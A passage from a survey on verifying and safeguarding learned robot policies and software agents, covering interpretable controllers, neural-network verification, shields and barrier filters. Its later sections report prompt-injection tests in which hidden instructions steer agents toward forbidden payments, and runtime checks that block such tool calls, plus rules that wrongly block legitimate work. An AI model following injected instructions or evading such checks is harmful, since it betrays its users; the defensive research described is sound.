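Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, tried to make the neural network itself small enough to inspect. Their controller, based on the nervous system of a threadworm, steered a car with 19 control neurons joined by 253 connections. They trained it on recordings of people driving around Boston and tested it on a real car, where it coped with noisy images on which larger networks failed. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) examined single neurons in controllers of this kind and found one that made finer corrections when the car was to the right of the lane's centre.

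The 19 neurons never received the camera image, though. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that a conventional image network processed the pixels first and passed its output to them, and that the team trained the two parts together. The complete system had 75,000 trainable parameters, far more than the 19 neurons use. An investigator could study how the steering depended on the 32 values from the image network, but those values had no names, and the step from picture to value was as opaque as before. The system also did only one job, lane keeping.

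### Do programs generalise better?

A small loss of performance in familiar situations would matter less if readable policies worked better in unfamiliar ones. Several papers had reported that policies written as programs did, and Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined four of these papers. In the earlier racing tests, the neural networks drove faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs' slower speed kept them from crashing, so they halved the reward for speed and trained the networks again.

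The cautious networks took 77 seconds for a lap that had taken 54, and most of those that learned their training track could now finish unfamiliar tracks. Of the 13 that learned the easier training track, 76% completed one new track and 69% completed the other. All four that learned the harder training track completed both of its test tracks. The other 28 of the 45 networks never learned to finish their training track.

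The comparison was even less fair in Karel, a grid world in which an agent navigates mazes and collects markers. The programs could check only the cells around the agent, while one of the neural policies received the whole grid. That network scored almost zero on every task when it was tested on grids of 100 by 100 cells after training on much smaller ones. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the programs' limited view plus its own last action, and it scored perfectly on four of five tasks. A network that receives only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

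Some of the programs' apparent advantage therefore came from people's choices about what the programs could observe. A third test, leaving a tight parking space, had no clear winner. Two of the 30 programs and none of the networks succeeded from all 100 starting positions in the tighter test spaces, but the networks had a slightly higher average success rate, 18% against 16%.

Rajabpour and colleagues then proposed a task that should favour programs, a maze with few walls to follow, which requires remembering where one has been. In 21 rounds, FunSearch found breadth-first search, a textbook method for exploring a maze. This program solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells perfectly, while the neural policies scored about 0.1 out of 1 on both. This comparison is also uneven, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and the method was very probably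 in the training data of the language model that wrote the program. The result still shows how a program can be correct for mazes of every size, which a high score on sample mazes cannot establish.

Slowing the cars down is an example of a broader conflict. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studied planning problems in which older symbolic methods can learn policies that provably work for every instance. Neural policies could often generalise in the same way. The paper attributes their failures to limits on what that type of network can represent and to the fact that in some domains no policy can be both general and optimal.

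### Is the trade-off a myth?

The best-known argument that accuracy and readability need not conflict comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but three rules predict about as well on data from one Florida county. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

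Rudin also objects to measuring the trade-off by comparing a modern neural network with CART, a method for fitting trees from 1984, because this shows the weakness of an old fitting method and not of trees in general. Her preferred methods search for the model that minimises the share of errors plus λ times the model's size. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. Readable models can also end up more accurate, because they help people spot mistakes in the data. On records of failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while correcting the data after reading the models brought significant improvements.

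Rudin's later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), argues that we should expect this when outcomes are partly random, as arrests and cable failures are. No model can predict such outcomes very well, and many different models do about equally well, so a simple one is likely to be among them.

Other measurements on tabular data mostly suggest that readable models are only slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models lost a little accuracy, and another on public-policy data that found no direct trade-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin with a comparison in which an opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks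 a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper concludes that people can keep the more accurate model and explain it afterwards with little loss. That holds only if the explanations are faithful, which a high score does not prove.

A more important reply for robots is that Rudin's cases start with meaningful inputs. Age and number of earlier offences are already the right variables to use, and she limits her argument to structured data with meaningful features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, acknowledges that a single pixel or word is not useful on its own, but still argues that an interpretable robotic surgeon need not be worse than an opaque one. This is a prediction, not a measured result, and her 2025 explanation gives it little support. She attributes the competitiveness of simple models to randomness, which vision lacks because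 an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. She also says that very complex networks dominate vision and language. In an earlier paper, she argues that designers can build some readable structure into a vision network without losing accuracy, but this does not make the whole network readable.

A decision tree over raw pixels would have to test whether a particular pixel is red, but the hob's warning lamp falls on a different pixel each time the robot moves. Open instructions such as "clear the table" are also difficult, because nobody can list every relevant feature of a home beforehand. The strongest readable policies avoided both problems. VIPER's Pong tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, although its teacher worked from images. Kohler and colleagues gave their Atari policies lists of objects. A robot in a new home normally needs another neural network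 to produce such a list from camera images.

Code written by a language model doesn't remove this dependence. Even if the kitchen robot ran a short program that checked for heat before putting the bowl down, the check would rely on an image network to detect the hot ring.

Regulators could still ask for the comparison. Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally good readable one exists, or, more mildly, that developers should have to report how well readable methods do. A household robot has no fully readable alternative, but the milder rule could apply to a modular system such as Shen and colleagues', whose object list and plan people can read. Developers would have to run the robot's own policy and the modular system on the same household tasks, and buyers could then see how much the readable steps reduce performance.

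## What can formal verification prove about a learned policy?

An automatic solver found the starting position that defeated the 31-node Pong tree. Similar tools can search for inputs that make a neural network behave badly, and showing that no such input exists proves that the network never behaves that way.

The search needs a network N, a condition P that describes the inputs of interest, and a condition Q that describes the outputs engineers want to rule out. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question as

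∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

Formal verification checks whether any input x satisfies P and makes the network produce an output that satisfies Q. P and Q together form the specification.

Suppose the rule is that the kitchen robot must never release an object above a ring hotter than 50 degrees, and that a small network turns the ring's temperature and the gripper's position into a command to open or close the gripper. P is then "the gripper is above the ring and the ring is hotter than 50 degrees", and Q is "the command is to open". If a tool finds an input that satisfies both, engineers can run the network on this counterexample and see the fault. If the tool shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule. The tool may also run out of time without an answer.

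### Why the search is hard

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any fixed choice of which units pass their sums on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can answer the question quickly. A unit whose sum could be positive or negative for inputs in P leaves two cases to check, so n such units may leave 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

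A well-designed tool can skip most of these cases, but probably not always. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, none of which has a known one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof of this, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs gaps in it.

The hardness half of the proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. Then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The sum of m such clauses is m exactly when every clause is true, so a tool that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach m could also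 solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty does not depend on depth. They also show that it becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. These are worst-case results. In practice, a narrow condition P often fixes the state of most units, and tools can then handle networks with millions of weights.

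### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The aim is to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The forbidden condition Q is therefore y > 0.6.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁. The sum x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1. Because 1 is more than 0.6, the proof fails.

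The property is still true. The value 1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at the same x, but h₁ is 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same x.

Splitting the input at 0.5 solves the problem. For x up to 0.5, h₂ is zero and y = x, which is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 upwards, h₂ = x − 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. The network is linear on each half, so y can be written as an exact formula in x, and on the upper half the x terms cancel. Intervals alone would still fail there, because they allow y to reach 1. Only h₂ needed a split, because x is never negative and h₁ is always active.

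Another method avoids the split. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, so α(x − 0.5) is a lower bound on h₂. This gives y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), which is at most 1 − α/2 over the whole range. With α = 0 the bound is 1, as before, but with α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the property in one step. Modern tools automatically search for good slopes for very many units at once.

### The tools and the sizes they handle

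Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU relations, repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it several times.

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, in place of a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations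 can cover every value in a continuous range.

One rule required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, nearby, and flying at certain speeds and headings. Reluplex proved one version of this rule for 42 networks in about eight hours. A rule about distant, slower aircraft took more than four days and 1.5 million case splits to prove for 41 networks, and the attempts on the remaining four timed out.

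The best tools now combine sloping bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. A tool first computes bounds for the whole region P. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the region, or splits on the state of an undecided unit, and computes bounds for each piece. It repeats this until it proves the property for every piece or finds a counterexample. Graphics processors can handle many pieces in parallel.

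*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which the coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months, settled 3,108. The table describes some of the problems.

| Problem set | Weights in the network | Numbers in each input | What a proof covers |
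|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice for whole ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One picture, with tiny changes to every pixel |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | One picture, with tiny camera movements |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | One picture, with changes to between one pixel and all of them |

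Recent VLAs have three to seven billion weights, roughly 20 to 50 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest of these networks. Their architecture also makes them harder to verify. VGGNet16 is a plain chain of simple layers, whereas VLAs are built on transformers, which multiply computed values by one another and so don't break down into linear pieces as a ReLU network does. The two vision transformers in the table had at most three layers, and a VLA with three billion weights is about 40,000 times larger than either. Their designers had replaced one of the usual operations to make proofs easier, and the networks labelled only about 60% of their test images correctly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, also finds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks.

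The properties are also narrow. For the vision transformers, a proof guarantees that the label stays the same if each colour value in one picture changes by at most 1/255 of its range. In the MetaRoom set, designed with indoor robots in mind, the properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of 0.00025 degrees. A bump could easily shift a robot's camera mount further than that.

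Developers can train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this lowers its accuracy. In another problem set, one network labelled 83.5% of small pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under changes of up to 2/255. Training for changes of up to 8/255 reduced these figures to 57.2% and 35.5%. Making walking-robot policies readable involves a similar loss, but the benefit here is a guarantee instead of a policy that people can follow.

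An auditor also has to trust the tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually depends on complicated software. The competition recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Rounding is another difficulty, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers use approximate ones. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, that tools should output a proof with the verdict, which a separate program could check.

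### Proofs about a robot in motion

Showing that a network never gives one forbidden command is not enough to show that a car never crashes. Each command changes the car's position, which changes the next input, which changes the next command. A closed-loop proof covers this whole cycle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the cycle with the formula

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε)·δ

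Here xₜ is the state at step t, such as position and speed, and F describes how the state would change without any command. The controller's command is u(xₜ), B describes how the command acts on the machine, ε is a small disturbance and δ is the length of a step. The tool starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state reachable one step later, and repeats. If no set overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe from every state in the first set for the number of steps computed.

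Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the standard test problems for this kind of proof. In one, a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units drives a car behind another that suddenly brakes. The verification tool must show that for the next five seconds, or 50 consecutive commands, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The following car's initial speed ranges only from 30 to 30.2 metres per second.

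The starting sets are narrow because errors build up from step to step. Suppose a robot halves its distance x to a target at each step, so that the command is u = −0.5x and the new distance is x + u. If x starts between 0 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it puts the new distance between −0.5 and 1, when the true range is 0 to 0.5. The calculated range grows by half at every step while the true range shrinks by half, so after ten steps they are about 58 and 0.001 wide. A tool would therefore report a possible collision even though the robot is almost at its target.

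The cause is the same as in the two-unit network, where interval arithmetic ignored a shared x, and the remedy is similar. Akinwande and colleagues join all the time steps into one graph of the controller and the physics, which preserves the links between steps. Their tool then splits undecided units, as well as regions where its straight-line approximation of the physics is too loose. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scale the central obstacle. They write that the best tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of real autonomous machines.

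### Putting the camera in the loop

The controllers in these examples all receive a short list of measurements, but an end-to-end policy receives images. No formula turns a car's position into the picture its camera will take, so the tool cannot compute the next set of commands from a set of positions.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a second neural network, which draws a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale picture for each state. Earlier researchers had used image models that also take a random input, which makes the pictures more varied. A verification tool has to allow for every value of that input, including combinations that produce pictures no camera would take. Geng and colleagues removed the input, so that each state gives exactly one picture, and the ranges that the tool computed for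 the safety margin became 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

The method was tested on three simple control tasks and on a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle. The policies were small, with about 37,000 weights each, and the proofs covered 20 steps. For the car, 20 steps is two seconds, during which it must neither hit the vehicle nor stop more than 3.5 metres behind it. The tool reached a verdict within its time limit for about 92% of the starting states in the pole-balancing task, but only 44% in the braking task. On average, 67% to 78% of the unnecessary width in the computed ranges came from the image model and the policy, and the rest came from the physics.

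The proofs apply to a system in which the image model has replaced the camera, a limit Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the results carry over to the system with the camera depends on how closely the model's images match the camera's, which the team could measure only on samples. In the braking task, the car's path with the image model differed from its path with recorded images by an average of 4.45% of the range of possible states. The recorded images also came from a simulator, so moving to a physical car would add another difference.

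Every proof about a machine depends on a simplified model, including proofs that use equations for braking. Engineers can measure a tyre's grip and add a margin for error, but nobody knows how to put a reliable upper limit on the error of a learned image model in situations outside its data. Geng and colleagues also reward their model for generating images that make the policy act as it would on the camera's images. This adds a complication because the model is partly fitted to the policy under test. When they gave this reward too much weight, the policy's actions stayed accurate but the generated images got much worse.

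For the kitchen robot, an image model might draw the worktop from the positions of the arm and the bowl. If the ring's temperature were not also an input, the model could not draw the warning lamp only when the ring is hot. A tool could then correctly prove that the policy always sets the bowl down gently on a flat surface, but a real bowl set on a hot ring would still melt, because the proof would cover only a kitchen in which hobs are never hot.

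### Conditions that nobody can write

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the limited range of properties that tools can express as challenges for verifying neural networks. Faster tools would not solve the second problem. Even with a solver fast enough for a policy with seven billion weights, to rule out the melted bowl an engineer would still have to write the condition P, which has to pick out, from all possible camera images, those that show a plastic bowl above a hot hob.

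Sälzer and Lange's version of the problem allows only conditions in which a weighted sum of inputs is at most some constant. "The red value of pixel 40,112 is at least 200" fits this form, but such conditions can't identify the lamp any better than a decision tree over raw pixels could. Newer languages can express more. The latest version of VNN-LIB, the format used in the competition, allows nonlinear formulas and several networks in one property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes other languages, such as Vehicle and CAISAR, that let engineers state properties at a higher level. These languages make it easier to write down an existing definition, but nobody has defined a plastic bowl in terms of pixels.

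One workaround is to train a second network to recognise hot hobs and let P be "the second network reports a hot hob". The proof would then cover only the images in which that network reports one. If it misses the lamp in bright sunlight, the proof does not limit what the policy does.

Another workaround, and the usual one in competitions, is to avoid defining objects. The property requires the policy to give the same answer for every picture that is almost identical to a given one. Proving this shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. If the policy puts the bowl on the hot hob in the original picture, it will provably do the same in all the similar ones. Demanding more stability could make things worse, because a policy that provably never changes its movement when a few pixels change would ignore the warning lamp.

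Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are measurements. Corsi and colleagues note that many robot safety rules, such as keeping clear of obstacles, need only distances or the robot's position. They therefore verify a small network that receives these readings and leave the large model unverified.

The rule being verified can itself be wrong. One rule for ACAS Xu was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the rule was too strict. The kitchen rule, that the robot never releases anything above a hot ring, has a similar fault. It keeps the robot from melting a bowl, but it also stops it from putting a saucepan on to cook.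 Allowing saucepans means telling them apart from plastic bowls, so the specification must again cover what the camera sees.

Robot researchers also use the word "verifier" more loosely. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works, treats formal and rule-based checks as one class among several. Other classes use a policy's own judgement or a prediction of what will happen next. Developers who say they "verified" a VLA may therefore mean only that a learned model scored its movements.

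### The program around a software agent

A software agent's actions are text, so it is easy to write a precise condition on them, such as "the command deletes a file outside the project folder." But a proof about the language model itself would have to cover every text the model might receive, including web pages written to mislead it.

Random sampling creates another obstacle. At each step the model gives a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the usual formula never gives exactly zero. If the next word is drawn at random without restrictions, every command has some chance of appearing, however small, so no one can prove that the model will never write a particular command.

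The competition's only set of language problems shows what tools can currently prove about text. The task is to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the points. A tool then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. A proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box.

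The program that surrounds an agent's model is much better suited to proof than the model itself. The model only outputs a request, and ordinary code carries it out or refuses it. Engineers can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text and prove that the code never deletes a file outside the project folder. The size of the model makes no difference to such a proof. Corsi and colleagues do something similar with robots, since their safety property must hold for every signal that the large model could send to the small network, including signals based on a hallucination.

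Formal methods already work on some ordinary software. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification, and Amazon Web Services uses automatic solvers to check its customers' access rules. For an agent, similar proofs could cover which tools it can use, which files and accounts each tool can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. For example, a proof could show that no payment above 100 euros goes out unless a person has confirmed it.

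A proof that an agent can't leak data has to cover every route by which data could leave, because the agent can combine tools. A ban on emails to outside addresses achieves little if the agent can also run code with internet access. The proof also depends on an accurate description of each tool. If the delete command follows links into other folders and its description omits this, the proof doesn't cover the command the computer actually runs.

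An action can also be permitted and still be wrong. An agent told to tidy the project folder might delete the only copy of a report that the user still needs, without breaking any rule about folders. "Never delete a file that somebody still needs" is hard to write as a condition on commands, just as "a plastic bowl on a hot hob" is hard to write as a condition on pixels.

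## Can a small verified component make a large unverified policy safe?

A program that checks an agent's commands can enforce a rule whatever text the language model produces. Robot engineers can do the same with a small component that sits between the large policy and the motors and can change or block any movement. A safety proof then has to cover only that component.

### Shields, barrier functions and backup controllers

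A shield checks each action that the policy proposes against a written rule and replaces any action that breaks the rule with a permitted one. On the kitchen robot, a shield could keep the gripper closed whenever the policy commanded it to open above a ring hotter than 50 degrees. Corsi and colleagues point out that finding a safe substitute can take too long when the robot has a continuous range of movements and several rules to satisfy. They also note that the substitute may be bad for the task, even if it is close to the original movement.

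A shield also has to act early enough, because a fast arm can't stop at once. Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how quickly a machine can approach danger. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

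ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the boundary, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. If the policy's command breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the inequality.

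Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a shelf at speed v, and h is the gap minus a safety margin. Then ḣ = −v, and with α(h) = 10h the inequality becomes v ≤ 10h. The gripper can move at one metre per second when h is 10 centimetres, but only 10 centimetres per second when h is one centimetre. Real controllers issue commands at intervals, so designers also have to check how far the gripper can move between commands. At 20 commands per second, one step can use up at most half of the remaining distance h. With α(h) = 30h, one step could use up one and a half times that distance, and the gripper would enter the margin.

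Most VLAs output a chunk of movements at once, which complicates filtering. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that corrects the whole chunk together, and it steered an arm around a bottle. The paper's version of the standard filter also contains a slack variable, which allows some violation of the inequality. Slack lets the filter return a command even when none fully complies, but it removes the strict guarantee.

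A backup controller is a simple manoeuvre that engineers can analyse fully, such as braking in a straight line. Before each step, a monitor calculates whether the backup could still bring the machine to a safe state after that step. If not, the backup takes over immediately. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the policy's next action is to hold that speed for half a second, the car will cover 5 metres before it can brake, so the monitor allows the action only if more than 15 metres of road are clear. This safety argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, but it does require a safe state that the backup can reach. Stopping may not be enough, because an arm that freezes while holding a plastic bowl just above a hot ring will still melt the bowl.

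### A large controller and a 64-unit safety network

In Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, the small component picks the action itself. A foundation model, a large network pretrained on general data, receives the camera image and the instruction and outputs a vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each constrained to lie between −1 and 1. A safety network with two layers of 32 units receives this vector and readings from a few safety sensors, such as laser distances or the robot's position, and picks one of three or four movement commands.

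The rules refer only to the safety sensors. One rule for the indoor robot forbids driving forward when the three central laser distances are 20 centimetres or less. If s stands for the sensor readings, z for the vector and S for the safety network, every rule has the form

s ∈ R ⇒ S(s, z) ∉ A, for every z with entries between −1 and 1

where R is a range of sensor readings and A is the set of commands forbidden in that range. The limits on z keep the space that the verification tool has to search finite.

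The tool divides the safety network's input space into boxes and certifies the boxes where the network satisfies every rule. When an input falls in a certified box, the command goes straight to the motors. Otherwise, a shield checks the command and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations with the shield on in any of the four simulated settings they tested. The table gives the other results as percentages, except for the proof times.

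| Setting | Input space certified | Proof time | Violations, no shield | Success, no shield | Success with shield | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot in a flat arena | 99.4 | 23 seconds | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.09 |
| Wheeled robot indoors, custom model | 78.9 | 25 minutes | 1.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 0.12 |
| Wheeled robot indoors, VLA | 91.2 | 45 minutes | 2.7 | 80.1 | 68.2 | 1.13 |
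| Four-legged robot outdoors | 82.7 | 55 minutes | 1.6 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 0.74 |

Shielding lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points in three of the settings, but by 11.9 points with the VLA. There the shield replaced only 1.13% of commands, or five or six in a full 500-step episode, so a few replacements can apparently make a policy fail. The certified share does not reliably predict this loss, since it was larger for the VLA than for the other indoor robot. Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the shield can reduce the policy's score, but the limit grows with the number of steps. With 8.8% of the input space uncertified, the limit over 500 steps is at least 44 times the maximum score, so it rules out no possible loss.

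The team then ran a variant of the indoor policy on a real wheeled robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, without retraining it. Over 18 runs, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is good evidence that the shield works outside the simulator, but 18 runs are too few to establish a low collision rate. A robot that collides in 15% of runs would complete 18 runs without a collision about one time in twenty.

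The certificate is also weaker than the proofs that tools such as Reluplex produce, because the FEARL tool relies partly on sampling. It is configured for 99.99% confidence that the safety network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region. For the real robot, the team accepted 97.6% confidence to keep the calculation manageable. Nothing catches any remaining errors, because commands in the certified region skip the shield.

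The 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of running time. If the indoor robot with the custom model met all inputs equally often, it would break a rule there in at most 0.4% of steps (0.5% of 78.9%). If it met some inputs 50 times as often as the average, the limit would rise to about 20%. Robots spend most of their time in a small part of the input space, so the evidence for a low violation rate in practice comes from the tests as well as the certificate.

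All of these robots only had to choose a direction of travel. An arm that folds laundry needs many joint commands at once, and Corsi and colleagues have not shown that a network with 64 hidden units could produce them.

### Adding a filter to an existing VLA

A developer who already has a VLA can filter its output without retraining it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, did this with π0.5:

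1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints give the positions of points on its surface.
3. The software encloses these points in the smallest possible ellipsoid and represents the gripper by another.
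4. The barrier function h measures the gap between the ellipsoids, and the filter corrects the VLA's movement as little as possible to satisfy the inequality, with α(h) = 10h.

The correction takes about a third of a millisecond. Hu and colleagues tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then got in the way.

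However, success on long tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. This is likely because the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as higher above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes training on more varied demonstrations, so that the policy can continue from wherever the filter leaves the arm.

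Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle, yet the robot still collided in 31.1% of episodes. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object or the detector misplaced it. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

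### Rules that check tool calls

For software agents, the equivalent of a shield is ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs. Writing the rules into the agent's instructions is not enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet 5 agent given the rules still made forbidden calls in 13 to 15% of the episodes designed to provoke such calls.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such checks. Their system uses a language model once, in advance, to turn a written policy into fixed rules. For a simulated bank, it produced three rules. The agent can pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history, it can accept a password only from the account holder, and it can't change anything unless the user requests it. Attackers hid instructions in material that the agent read while working.

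Without the rules, the attackers succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs. No attack succeeded with the rules in place, although the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 runs. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The test had only 16 such tasks, so the true loss could be from zero to about 21 percentage points.

One of the lost tasks shows how a rule of this kind can block a legitimate payment. The user told the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill itself. The rule blocked the payment, just as it would block a payment to an account number that an attacker had planted in the same file. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, however, the agent followed the hidden instructions but sent the money to somebody already in the transaction history, so the rules allowed the payment.

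A fixed rule can give the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules, which it treats as an executable policy and not as proof that the policy is complete. Only 10 of Yu and colleagues' 79 candidate rules for an airline passed automatic checks. One faulty candidate blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two that perform the login.

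Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, audited their hand-written rules for an airline agent. The cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage rule was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. Even so, a set of four rules raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%. The airline's software had been carrying out forbidden changes without an error message, which left the booking database wrong and made the task fail. As with Hu and colleagues' obstacles, blocking an action improved results where that action would have made the task fail.

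An agent also has to find another way to do its task when the checker blocks an action. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used a language model as the checker instead of fixed rules. The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks safely because they rarely recovered from a block. Both agents ran on models that are small by current standards.

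*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) helps the agent recover from refused calls by verifying its plan before it acts. The agent writes the plan in a small formal language, and an automatic program verifier checks every path through it. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent can look up the remaining steps of the plan.

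He and colleagues recorded no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models when their checks were in place. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of a set of long computer tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With the checks it finished 18.6%, all within the rules. The team counted only violations of the rules it had written, 24 to 41 for each set of tasks, and it corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

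*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that rules that refuse too much lead developers to switch the protection off entirely. These tests don't measure that failure.

### Errors that a safety layer inherits

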